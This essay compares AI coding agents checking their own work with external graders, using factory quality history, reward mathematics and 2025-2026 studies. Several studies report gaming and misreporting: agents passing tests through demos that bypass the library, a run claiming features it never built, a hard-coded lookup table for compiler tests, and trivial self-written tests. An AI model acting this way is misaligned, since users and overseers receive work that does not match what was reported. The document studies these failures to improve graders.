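# Self-verification by AI agents versus reliance on external graders

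## Inspection, ownership and how agents are graded

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Programmers now give agents whole jobs, such as repairing a fault or adding a feature. An external grader, meaning any check outside the agent that scores or accepts its work, usually determines whether the result is good. The grader may be a suite of automatic tests, a second model acting as judge, or a human reviewer. An agent can also practise self-verification, which means choosing and running checks on its own work before handing it over.

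How an agent's checking of its own work relates to outside checks is unsettled. An agent that has trained and worked under outside checks may have picked up the habit of checking for itself, or it may have learned only how to satisfy the checker. It is also unclear whether instructions or training can give an agent what quality managers in industry call ownership of quality. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents in 2025 and 2026, because code is easy to test automatically, and some of it may not apply to work such as legal research, which has no test suite.

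*Building to the Test* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent was asked to write a software library, which is code that other programs can call. When the agent could consult the tests as it worked, it wrote the behaviour they checked directly into a throwaway demonstration program. The tests passed, but the library was either missing or present only as dead code that nothing ran. A user who looked only at the test results would have accepted the work and discovered the problem only when they tried to use the library.

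### The argument against the inspection department

Factories faced a version of this problem about a century ago. Juran (1995), in *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States*, traced it to a division of labour. A craftsman inspected his own goods and sold them to neighbours, so he had a personal stake in their quality. Late in the nineteenth century, American factories adopted Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", under which engineers planned the work and workers carried it out. Output rose but quality fell. To restore the balance, factory managers moved inspectors from the production supervisors' control to central inspection departments.

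When a defective product reached a customer, upper managers commonly asked the chief inspector why he had let it out, and less often asked the production manager why he had made it that way. In time, Juran wrote, people came to believe that inspectors were responsible for quality. At the Hawthorne Works, the Bell System's telephone factory, 5,200 of more than 40,000 employees worked in the quality department around 1928. The production departments concentrated on schedules, productivity and piecework earnings.

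Juran knew Hawthorne first-hand, and he offers a believable mechanism in which workers take less care because the blame for defects shifts to the inspector. But his account does not isolate the effect of the inspectors, since workers paid by the piece had a reason to hurry no matter who inspected their work. Juran also conceded that many American goods of the period earned a good reputation for quality. The idea that a separate inspector makes producers careless is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but the factory record does not establish it.

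Critics of inspection usually cite W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician whose teaching helped reshape Japanese industry after 1950. The third of his fourteen points for managers begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" (quoted in Baudin 2012, *Deming's Point 3 of 14*). He gives his reasons in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*. Inspection comes too late, because the quality, good or bad, is already in the product. Routine inspection bores and tires inspectors. Adding more inspectors can make matters worse, since each relies on the others. Deming told of a printing firm where eleven people read every proof and customers still complained about errors, because each reader had left the job to the other ten.

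Deming and Juran differed more on the producer's role than the slogan suggests. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) attributed about 85 per cent of trouble to faults of the system, which only management can correct, and about 15 per cent to causes specific to a worker or machine. He offered these figures only as an indication of his experience. One of his examples was a small shoe manufacturer whose operators kept stopping to rethread their sewing machines. The owner blamed carelessness, but the cause was cheap thread he had bought himself, which the operators could not have fixed by working more carefully. Deming saw little use in exhorting workers to do better. In an earlier speech, *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, Deming (1971) even called it irrelevant to his principles whether a worker inspects his own work, because once the worker's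 process is stable, further effort on his part will not reduce the defects.

### When inspection pays

Deming still saw a need for some inspection. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad* he made exceptions for work in which mistakes are unavoidable but intolerable, such as complex integrated circuits or bank calculations, and he valued inspecting small samples to see whether a process was steady. In a 1971 speech he asked that inspection results be reported quickly to the individual worker. He also mocked a company that had lowered its defect count by removing eight of its ten inspectors, only for the defective goods to come back later with claims. Baudin observed that car makers who took Deming's advice still test every engine before assembly. Software engineering also has a tradition of having people independent of the developers verify critical programs.

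For incoming parts Deming gave a rule. Let *p* be the average share of defective items, *k₁* the cost of inspecting one item, and *k₂* the cost of putting things right when a defective item gets through. Inspect everything if

*p* × *k₂* > *k₁*,

and otherwise inspect nothing beyond the samples that show whether *p* is holding steady. The derivation takes two lines. Write *k* for the cost of finding a good replacement for a bad item. Inspecting everything costs *k₁* + *pk* per item, and inspecting nothing costs *p*(*k₂* + *k*). The replacement cost drops out when one subtracts, which leaves a comparison of *k₁* with *pk₂*.

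SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats two of Deming's worked examples. A television manufacturer paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing would save money only if more than 1 per cent of circuits were bad. Only 0.015 per cent were. By testing every circuit, the company wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with sixty circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, so an unchecked transaction cost 50 cents on average, and the store did best to check them all.

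The rule makes three assumptions that matter for agents. It assumes that *k₂* is known, but Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, pointed out that the largest part of *k₂* is often damage to a company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. It also assumes that inspection finds every defect. If a check catches only a share *d* of them, its benefit falls to *d* × *p* × *k₂*. Finally, it assumes that *p* depends only on the supplier, whereas in Juran's story *p* rises because somebody else is inspecting. Suppose that an agent gets 10 per cent of its tasks wrong when it works alone and 15 per cent when a reviewer follows it, and that the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors. Then 6 per cent of the tasks reach the user with an error, which is fewer than without the reviewer but more than the 4 per cent expected if *p* were fixed.

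### How an agent works, and where a grader can stand

An agent begins with a user's request and standing instructions from its developer. The model writes text that includes a command, such as to open a file, change a line or run a program. Software around the model carries out the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. This cycle continues until the agent declares the work finished or runs out of time or budget. Any self-verification happens within the cycle, through commands the agent could have left out.

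Developers shape such behaviour partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes behaviour more likely when an automatic check scores its result highly. In a simplified example for code, the model attempts one task eight times, and a program runs tests on each result and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In a common version of the method, the training program then subtracts the group's average from each score. If three attempts pass, the average is 0.375, so each passing attempt counts as +0.625 and each failing one as −0.375. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the steps in passing attempts slightly more likely and those in failing attempts slightly less likely. In this simple form, every step in an attempt gets the same credit, so a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a careful check if the tests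 pass at the end.

A grader can be used at three points. During training, its scores change the model's parameters. During work, the agent can run the grader, read the result and try again, so the result affects its next steps but not its parameters. After work, the grader accepts or rejects what the agent has delivered, and the agent learns nothing from the verdict unless developers later use it for training. A single test suite can be used at all three points, which makes its effects easy to confuse.

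A prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) requires test-driven development, in which a programmer first writes a failing test and then the least code that will make it pass. The agent must "let the bar, not intuition, decide when you are finished", where the bar is the red or green indicator of test results, and it may submit only when all relevant tests are green. As safeguards, the agent must derive its tests from the reported issue, never from what the code currently returns, and must leave existing tests alone. The bar shows the same green for tests the agent wrote, which are self-verification, and tests that came with the project, which are an external grader.

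Visible tests are tests the agent can run or read while it works. Held-out tests check the same requirements but are never shown to the agent, so researchers can use them to find out whether code that passes visible tests meets those requirements. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) compared the two in 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, a small model by the standards of late 2026. The researchers identified the first test run the agent passed, then applied held-out tests to its patch, the proposed change to the code. In 52 per cent of the runs, the agent had run tests from the same file or module as the held-out tests, and 72 per cent of those patches passed the held-out tests. When the agent had run other tests from the project, or only its own script, 60 per cent passed.

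Patches that changed the right file succeeded more often, but 28 per cent of them still failed. At that rate, Deming's rule favours checking every patch again if a missed fault costs more than about 3.6 times as much as the check, assuming the check would find the fault.

A patch that fails held-out tests may simply contain an honest mistake. Reward hacking is something narrower: getting a high score through a flaw in the check without doing the intended task. The demonstration program that stood in for the missing library fits that description. (Reward-seeking is the broader term for acting on a belief about what the grader rewards, whether or not the check has a flaw.)

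### What ownership consists of

An agent has producer-side ownership of quality when it does all of the following:

- It starts a check unprompted.
- It aims the check at what the user requested.
- It repairs what the check turns up.
- It reports the rest truthfully, including what it did not check.
- It behaves the same way when no checker is present.

An agent can check its work but choose the wrong checks. ZenML's database of case studies on running language models in production includes an example involving Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Claude would change the code and run some checks, such as unit tests, which examine one small piece of a program in isolation. It would then mark features complete that did not work for a user. The remedy was to change the system by connecting a tool for operating a web browser, so that Claude could try a feature as a user would.

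Choosing what to test also takes ability. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) evaluated six coding agents on writing test suites from the specifications of 165 applications. A good suite passes the correct program and fails every "mutant", a version with a deliberate fault that violates some requirement. The agents could implement specifications that they could not test. An agent that delivers a faulty program with passing tests may therefore have been diligent but unable to think of the test that would have exposed the fault. Telling it to take more care would probably help little, just as Deming expected little from posters urging factory workers to do better.

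Truthful reporting requires more than true sentences. In the case of the missing library, "All tests pass" was accurate but would have left the user with a false belief about what had been built. Deming described a human equivalent in which a form needed five inspectors' signatures, and those who signed after the first inspector did so assuming that the first had looked at the part.

Consistency when no one is checking is the hardest part to establish, because a researcher who watches for it is also a checker. This consistency separates ownership from good behaviour under supervision. An agent that tests thoroughly because it expects a grade may produce excellent work for as long as it expects one.

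### Where the factory comparison is weak

Juran and Deming were writing about people, and much of their reasoning depends on workers' pay, pride and fatigue. Piecework earnings pushed Hawthorne's departments towards quantity, and Deming wanted managers to remove whatever kept workers from taking pride in what they made. An agent acts on tendencies from its training and on the instructions it is given. It might still work less carefully when a reviewer follows, because its training contained that pattern or because its instructions mention the reviewer, but attributing this to morale would be a guess.

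Some of those tendencies are misleadingly similar to human ones. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, the maximum amount of text it could take in at once, much like a tired worker at the end of a shift. Anthropic's engineers dealt with this by adding context resets, and the company uses the episode to show that assumptions about a model can become outdated as models improve. Unlike findings about human fatigue, which hold for the next generation of workers, a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

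Deming's statistics also depend on repetition, because his *p* comes from a stable process that makes the same part thousands of times. A coding agent gets a different task each time, some trivial and some very hard, so an average fault rate may be a poor guide to whether a particular patch is faulty.

Baudin distinguished inspection by people, who make errors and rely on one another, from automatic testing, which gives consistent results if the equipment is properly calibrated. The relevance of an automatic test, however, depends on whoever programmed it. Among graders of AI agents, test suites are a form of automatic testing, so Deming's remarks about boredom do not apply to them, but the concern about relevance fully does. A model that acts as judge falls somewhere between human inspection and automatic testing.

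The largest difference is that a grader used in training changes the agent directly. An inspector at Hawthorne could discourage a worker or make him complacent, but could not change him in that way. The grader's changes build up over a very large number of attempts, in which meeting a requirement that the tests leave out is never rewarded. In this respect, grading in training is more like the quick feedback to workers that Deming recommended than the sorting of finished goods that he opposed.

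## What a grader's reward teaches an agent about checking

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards aims at one quantity, the score an agent can expect from its grader. Write *x* for a task, *θ* for the model's parameters and *o* for one complete attempt, with every command and every check the agent runs on the way. The model gives each possible attempt a probability, π_θ(*o* | *x*), and the grader gives it a score, *r*(*o*). Training looks for the parameters that maximise

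E[*r*(*o*)], for *o* ~ π_θ(· | *x*),

or, in words, the average score over many attempts at the task. The formula has no term for checking, so a check counts only through its effect on the score.

The update subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also divide the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and call the result the attempt's advantage. If every attempt at a task gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

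Suppose the model runs a check in a share *q* of its attempts, and attempts score *S₁* on average with the check and *S₀* without it. The expected score is *qS₁* + (1 − *q*)*S₀*, which rises with *q* at the rate *S₁* − *S₀*. Training therefore makes the check more common if *S₁* is larger than *S₀* and rarer if it is smaller. If the check makes no difference to the score, training has no consistent effect on how often the model runs it, so useless checks can persist. Chen and colleagues cite analyses that found many such "fake" checks in models' reasoning, where the model appears to review its work but the review hardly affects the answer.

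### A worked example

A candidate solution is the first complete solution an agent reaches, before it checks and revises. Suppose that 60 per cent of candidates would pass the grader. The agent's own check finds an error in 60 per cent of the incorrect ones (its detection rate), and the agent repairs half of those. Checking then adds

0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12

to the expected score, which goes from 0.60 to 0.72.

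If the agent makes 32 attempts at a task and checks its work in half of them, the expected group average is 0.66. A pass then counts as +0.34 and a failure as −0.66, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Attempts with a check average +0.06 and those without average −0.06. In nearly one group in five, the attempts without a check would pass more often by chance, so the agent needs many tasks to learn the habit of checking.

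Checking can also lower the score. If the check raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of correct candidates, and the agent breaks half of those while trying to fix them, the average score falls by 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03. A long check may leave too few steps to finish the job, and some developers subtract a penalty for length. Training reinforces the check only if these losses total less than 0.12. The computing bill and the user's waiting time count only if the developer includes them in the score.

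The gain from checking shrinks as the model improves. Once 90 per cent of candidates pass, the same check adds only 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03. With a fixed penalty of 0.05 per check, training would encourage checking in a weak model and discourage it in a strong one, even if the remaining errors mattered just as much to users.

### Requirements that the grader leaves out

So far the grader has covered everything the user asked for. Suppose instead that its tests cover 70 per cent of the requirements, that each incorrect candidate has one fault, and that the faults are spread evenly across the requirements. A full check still corrects 12 candidates in a hundred, but it raises the score by only 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084. The remaining 0.036 of the gain benefits the user but does not raise the score. If checking lowers the reward by 0.07 for the covered requirements and by 0.03 for the rest, training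 will reinforce checks of the covered requirements and weaken checks of the others, provided the model can distinguish the two.

Economists have studied this problem in the design of wages. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. In a two-task version of the paper's model, a worker puts effort *t₁* into a measured task and *t₂* into an unmeasured one. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus *α* per unit of measured output, so the worker chooses the efforts that maximise *αt₁* − *C*(*t₁*, *t₂*), where *C* is the worker's personal cost of effort.

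If an hour on either task is equally burdensome to the worker, moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns a bonus without adding to the burden. Any bonus, however small, then draws all the effort to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

Less extreme cases depend on how the tasks interact. For a worker who does not mind risk, the best bonus is

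*α* = *B₁* − *B₂* × *C₁₂*/*C₂₂*.

Here *B₁* and *B₂* are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer, and *C₁₂*/*C₂₂* is the amount of unmeasured effort that one more unit of measured effort displaces. If *B₁* and *B₂* are both 1 and each unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, the bonus should be 0.5. If *B₁* and *B₂* are still 1 but effort on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the bonus should exceed 1.

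For an agent, the measured task is checking what the tests cover, and the unmeasured task is checking everything else. The distortion runs in the same direction as it does for a worker, but several assumptions about workers fail for agents. Effort is no personal burden to an agent, and its checks compete with one another only if the developer limits its steps or penalises length. A worker chooses effort in response to a known rate of pay, whereas a training update selects among behaviours the model happened to produce, so the model can drift towards the measured task without representing the grader. Training also maximises average reward, with no counterpart to a worker's dislike of risk, although the fixed-wage result holds without that dislike.

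Attention may also work differently for an agent than in the economic model. A worker who spends an hour on one task has an hour less for the other, but all of an agent's habits draw on the same parameters. Learning to reread the request before finishing could improve checks on both the requirements the grader covers and those it doesn't, which would make the two kinds of checking complements.

The economists' remedy, a fixed wage, has no equivalent in training. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people do some work willingly without a bonus, so a fixed wage still gets the unmeasured task done. A constant score makes every advantage zero, so the model stops learning. A developer who wants any improvement has to reward something measurable, and the effects stay in the model's parameters after the reward ends.

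### Shortcuts, and what happened when the rewards changed

Checking loses most of its value when an agent can pass without solving the task. If copying a published solution works 95 per cent of the time, the check in the example adds only 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.015. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team at Alibaba (2026) describes running into this problem while building rewards for coding agents. The team tried four reward designs, each for a different kind of work. The most detailed results concern test suites for repairs to existing software.

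The team took its repair tasks from past code changes on GitHub. The tests had to fail on the faulty code and pass once the original programmer's fix was applied. Tests that meet this rule detect some difference between the two versions, but not necessarily the one the instruction describes. One instruction described a package that failed to load when an optional library was missing, while the tests examined unrelated physics calculations. An agent could pass without fixing the loading problem, so checking that the package now loaded would have earned it no reward. The team used a judging agent to filter out tasks with such mismatches.

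Some agents also found the answer instead of working it out. One Qwen model retrieved an existing solution, such as the original fix, in 4.32 per cent of its attempts on the training tasks. Of those attempts, 72.34 per cent passed, compared with 59.99 per cent of all attempts. This correlation doesn't establish that retrieval caused the higher pass rate, but a reward based only on passing would tend to make retrieval more common.

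The team therefore added a monitor that checks the record of each attempt, including its commands, network requests and edits, for known shortcuts and lowers the reward when it finds one. During training, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts, which the team added to the monitor's list. The results below are averages over three sets of software repair tasks.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
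|---|---|---|
| Passed, and the monitor found a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed, and the monitor found none ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight percentage points while the clean rate rose by twenty. Someone who looked only at test results would have judged the new reward a failure. In the run without the monitor, the clean rate dropped sharply late in training while the pass rate stayed high, so test results alone would not have shown the drop.

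The team used the same monitor to set the penalty and to identify clean passes, which weakens the result. A model that had learned a shortcut missing from the list would also look clean. The size of the rise still suggests that the model did much more of the intended work, because an agent that only gave up its shortcuts would have lost the passes they produced without gaining clean ones. The rise does not show that the agent checked its work more carefully, because the team did not measure that.

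The other constructions in *The Verification Horizon* try to bring more of the user's wishes into the score:

- For web pages, a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and models learned to pad. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser avoided this, since padding does not make a button work.
- For everyday programming, the team drew on 125,528 records of engineers working with an assistant. After the opening requests, 20.0 per cent of the engineers' messages expressed disapproval and 3.5 per cent approval. Training towards approved behaviour and away from rejected behaviour raised the success rate on an internal benchmark from 14.8 to 28.1 per cent, compared with training that ignored the feedback.
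- For whole projects, an evaluating agent turned the specification into a checklist and inspected the code. Early versions often read the code without running it, and sometimes repaired the code before grading it. Training on projects that a version with better instructions had approved gave a score of 23.52, against 21.61 for an equal number chosen at random.

These graders cover requirements that a fixed test suite would miss, so more kinds of checking can raise an agent's reward. They also add judgements that a model may learn to exploit, as the padded web pages show. The Qwen team concluded that developers must keep rebuilding their graders as models improve.

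### Why a hidden grader can still teach real checking

In the 70 per cent example, training weakened the useful but unrewarded checks because the model could tell which requirements the tests covered. If the tests are hidden, the agent cannot tell which requirements will count, so it does best to check them all, as long as the expected gain of 0.084 outweighs the effort. The reward then reinforces a general habit of comparing the work with the request, which also catches faults in the 30 per cent that the grader never examines.

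Hidden tests can still be predictable. Over thousands of tasks, an agent may learn that the tests always run functions and never cover the documentation. Checking the documentation would then earn no reward, whether or not the agent ever saw a test. An agent trained with a hidden grader can learn to check thoroughly for the kinds of requirement the grader samples, but it gets no direct reward for checking other kinds.

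Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, trained an agent under a hidden grader and recorded how its checks changed. They removed one function or feature from working software and asked the agent to rebuild the missing part from a description of its behaviour. They also deleted the project's own tests for that part. They added the grading tests to the agent's environment only after it had finished, and gave a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The agent made 32 attempts at each task.

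Ye and colleagues put much of their effort into making the score trustworthy. They had agents search each environment for leaked solutions and rejected tasks where the agents found any. They also dropped tasks whose tests rejected correct solutions or accepted wrong ones, and tasks that a strong model always passed or always failed. That left 5,545 training tasks. After training, the model's pass rate on 200 separate tasks of the same kind rose from 35.0 to 44.7 per cent.

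The agent also checked its own work more as training progressed. The average number of distinct checking commands it ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 early in training to 2.53 late in training. This count includes project tests, temporary test programs and trial runs of the software, but not repeats. On three outside benchmarks, the average rose from 0.80 to 0.96 for software repair, from 2.01 to 2.61 for command-line work, and from 0.93 to 0.99 for writing whole programs.

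Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task and stage of training (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). This comparison controls for task difficulty, but the agent may have had more room for checks when an attempt was already going well. Even if checking caused the whole difference, the effect was modest. About 60 per cent of attempts on these tasks failed, so checks would have turned roughly 7 in every 100 attempts that would otherwise have failed into passes, compared with 30 in the worked example.

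The findings of Ye and colleagues fit the argument that a hidden grader can reinforce checking, but they do not isolate the effect of hiding the tests, because the study had no comparison group trained with visible ones. Attempts also grew longer and included more reading of the code, so the additional checks may partly reflect a general shift towards longer work. Finally, counting commands does not show whether the checks addressed what the user had asked for.

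Checking more often does not necessarily improve an agent's judgement. When Chen and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics with rewards only for correct answers, the models' accuracy at judging another model's solutions changed by +0.37, −4.63 and +4.38 percentage points. Accuracy rose in all three when correct verdicts were rewarded instead. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that skill at judging a final answer rose with skill at producing answers (a correlation of 0.63), but skill at verifying the reasoning step by step could get worse.

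The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a much larger system, describes a similar gap, in which advanced models that produced good work often could not judge it reliably without a reference answer. An agent that can run its code has evidence that a model reviewing a mathematical argument lacks, so these results may overstate the problem for programming. They matter more when the agent has nothing to run.

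### When the agent's own tests decide its score

In *CodeMidas*, an agent's own tests could raise its score only by helping it write better code. But if the agent's tests are the grader, easy tests earn it more reward than rigorous ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model.

The agent received a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote the code. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The researchers kept a separate set of good tests to measure whether the code worked.

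Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the code's score also reinforced the agent's choices in writing the tests. After 300 to 400 training steps, the tests were becoming narrow. For a problem about capitalising letters in each word of a text, the agent tested only single words and an empty text. After about 500 steps, it typically wrote one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged.

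All of those tests were correct, so the judge deducted nothing. A real sorting program would have needed eight more characters, for a penalty of 0.016, and would have passed no additional tests. Training therefore favoured the wrong program, and the agent's measured score rose while its results on the separate tests were poor.

The researchers' alternative, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), gives each step credit only for its own immediate score, so the step that writes an easy test gets no credit when later code passes it. With the same judge and scoring, agents trained this way got lower measured scores but did better on the separate tests. On the sorting problem, the agent simply called Python's built-in sorting function.

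The experiment was artificial in an important respect, because the researchers told Gemini that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. Gemini already solved such problems well, and this instruction left room for training to improve it. The researchers believe the instruction affected learning in subtle ways, and they note that the length penalty probably strengthened the behaviour. But the incentive exists regardless of either choice, wherever an agent writes the tests that determine its own score and nobody rewards coverage.

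MONA removes the reward for making tests easy without adding one for making them thorough. An agent can still take shortcuts within a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it can prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseers would not foresee.

The same problem is more direct when a model's verdict on its own answer is the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse", in which the model comes to approve nearly every answer, right or wrong. With a separate grader, the model can raise its expected score only by producing more of the answers that the grader already rates highly. When the same parameters produce both the answer and the verdict, more lenient verdicts also raise the score, and the update does not favor better answers over leniency.

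## What changes when the agent can run the tests as it works

Tests can also affect an agent's work without training, because an agent that can run them during a task may use the results to decide when to stop.

An agent without tests has to decide whether it has finished by comparing its work with the request, which may be long or vague. An agent that can run tests has an easier rule, which is to fix whatever fails and stop when everything passes. A requirement that no test covers never produces a failure, so the agent returns to it only if it rereads the request for some other reason. The agent can therefore end up treating the task as finished once the tests pass, even when the request includes more than they cover.

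In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), one method had the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash revise its code after any visible test failed. In one set of 55 cases, every first version passed the visible tests, so the model made no revisions. Five of those programs failed hidden functional and security tests.

### A perfect score and an unused library

In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers gave agents a task with an unusually exact specification. The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, the component library behind Office 365 and Teams, as an equivalent library for Angular. The original has about 5,800 lines of code for React, which, like Angular, is a framework for building web pages. The agents could read that code whenever they were unsure how the table should behave. The task description asked for reusable building blocks and ruled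 out "monolithic demos".

The researchers ran GitHub Copilot's command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Their 222 tests operated the table in a browser, for instance by clicking a column header and checking the order of the rows. Since a library shows nothing on screen until an application uses it, the tests needed a demonstration program, or demo, to run against. Each model made three attempts under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in all:

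- The agent worked without the tests, and the researchers ran them afterwards.
- The agent could run the tests but saw only their names and whether they passed. Its instructions called them "a development aid, not as the goal".
- The agent could run the tests, and the instructions left out that warning and some other guidance. They told the agent to finish when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

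A test score cannot show whether the demo uses the library, so the researchers audited the code for four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. They called a function "detached" if the demo implemented it itself, either because the library lacked the function or because the demo didn't use the library's version.

| Condition | Claude: tests passed | Claude: detached functions | GPT: tests passed | GPT: detached functions |
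|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. They had checked their work with unit tests, which did not cover clicking and dragging. In one run, Claude considered a browser test but decided the unit tests were enough, and its library failed 33 of the 222 tests.

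When the agents could run the tests, eleven of twelve runs scored 221 or 222. But two of the six Claude runs and five of the six GPT runs had at least one detached function. One GPT run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, but in its closing message the agent listed sorting, selection and resizing among the things it had implemented.

To confirm the audit, the researchers replaced the code for a library function with code that did nothing, then reran that function's tests. In all twelve cases where the audit had found an unused library function, the scores stayed the same. In three comparison cases where the demo did use the library, disabling it broke 12 of 29 resizing tests in one run, and 15 and 7 of the 34 keyboard tests in the other two. These results are strong evidence that the demos did not use the functions the audit had identified as unused.

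With the supplied tests available, neither model wrote any unit tests of its own, even in the four Claude runs where the demo used the library throughout. Without them, the agents wrote between 1 and 11 files of unit tests per run. The supplied tests were better at finding faults in the table's behaviour, but a few tests of the library itself could have revealed that a library function was missing or unused, which the supplied tests could not.

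The warning that the tests were not the goal had no clear effect. All three Claude runs that received it kept the library in use, but only one of the three without it did. However, the two sets of instructions differed in several other ways, and three runs are too few to attribute the difference to the warning. Both GPT runs that received the warning and used the tests still had three detached functions.

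The remaining GPT run opened the test tool's help page but never ran the tests. It finished in about nine minutes with a library that passed 161 tests once the researchers connected it to a demo, much like the runs without tests. This suggests that detachment came from working through the tests rather than from having them available. But this is only one run, and the agent put little work into it overall.

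The researchers avoid the term reward hacking because every test was correct and a proper library would have passed them all. However, the suite could not identify which part of the code produced the behaviour.

The study covers one task and one tool, with three runs for each combination of model and condition. The demos also complicate the comparison. Agents that used the tests had to build a demo, which gave them a convenient place to put the tested behaviour. For agents without tests, the researchers wrote the demos and connected them to the libraries, so the zeros in the table's first row partly reflect the researchers' work. Tests that called the library directly might not have had the same effect. A reward that covers only tested behaviour would favour such results, but the researchers did not vary the models' training, so the experiment cannot show that training caused them.

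### The held-out gap

Auditing code by hand is slow. A quicker measure is the held-out gap between a program's results on visible and held-out tests:

Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(held-out),

where each *s* is the share of tests that the finished program passes. A program that passes 95 per cent of the visible tests and 60 per cent of the held-out ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a held-out test might also group the rows and filter the groups. The specification called for such combinations, and a reference program for each task passed both sets of tests. The study covered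 about 2,000 runs of coding agents, including Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6.

Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gap grew with program size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. The gap that one run in ten exceeded (the 90th percentile) rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. Size explained only part of the variation (*R*² = 0.21), and some large programs had small gaps.

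Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but honest mistakes can also produce a gap. Suppose each feature works in 95 per cent of its uses and failures are independent. A test of one feature passes 95 per cent of the time, and a test that needs five features passes 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, of the time. The gap is 18 points even though the agent took no shortcut. Larger programs have more features that must work together, so honest mistakes could account for some of the gap's growth with program size.

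The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate shortcuts were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but did not share the information they needed to work together. For this reason, one database passed all 15 visible tests but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones. The agent had, in effect, treated each visible test as a separate task and not built the system that connected them.

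The most extreme shortcut came in a task to build a compiler. The agent stored the expected results of the visible tests and looked them up, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The software managing the run selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Although no training took place, selecting by score had much the same effect as a training reward that favours shortcuts.

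Adding visible tests that each used several features together had mixed results. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, but that task had only 11 held-out tests, so each was worth about nine points. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. More tests can show an agent what it has missed, but they do not make it capable of building a system that passes them all.

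Human supervision does not remove the problem if the tests all omit the same kind of case. Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under continuous human supervision, using a large and widely respected test suite. The compiler passed 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones. Almost all of its roughly 50 held-out failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected. The development suite contained only valid programs, so nothing had prompted the agent to handle invalid ones.

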